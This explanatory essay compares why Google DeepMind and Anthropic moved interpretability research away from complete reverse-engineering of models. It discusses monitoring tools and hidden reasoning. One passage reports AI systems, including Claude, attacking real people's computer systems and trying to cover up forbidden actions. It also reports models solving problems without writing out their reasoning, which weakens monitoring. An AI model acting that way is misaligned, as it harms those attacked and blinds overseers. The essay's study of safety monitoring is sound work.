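Anthropic's team had been the best-known supporter of complete reverse-engineering. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses less on decomposing models completely and more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail.

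Both companies gave several reasons for changing course, and it helps to separate them.

| Reason | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointing results | Little progress towards complete explanations, with large errors remaining | A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult |
| Urgency | Dangerous systems might arrive within two to five years | Models reason more without writing it down, and real incidents need investigation |
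| Better alternatives | Steering, probes and prompts solve useful problems | Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors in use |

Only the disappointing results are evidence about whether complete reverse-engineering is possible, and that evidence is fairly weak. Several methods fell short within a few years, which doesn't mean that every method must fail.

The need for quick answers is easier to document. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what reasoning led a model to do these things, and they can't wait ten years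 for a complete theory. That would be a good reason to change priorities even if everyone agreed that one was achievable.

Google DeepMind's case depends less on how soon human-level AI arrives. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they would want quick feedback from practical tasks even if it were 20 years away, and they consider the promise of the new approach their strongest argument. That argument depends on the alternatives to complete reverse-engineering continuing to work. Anthropic's team does not yet consider its text-based tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence, and natural language autoencoders produce false claims about the prompts they describe. If such tools stop improving, a slower method that gives true explanations would look more worthwhile.

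DeepMind's advice was also about what one more researcher should do when Anthropic still put most of its effort into complete reverse-engineering. Anthropic has since shifted away from that goal too, so fewer people are working on it and one more would make a bigger difference.
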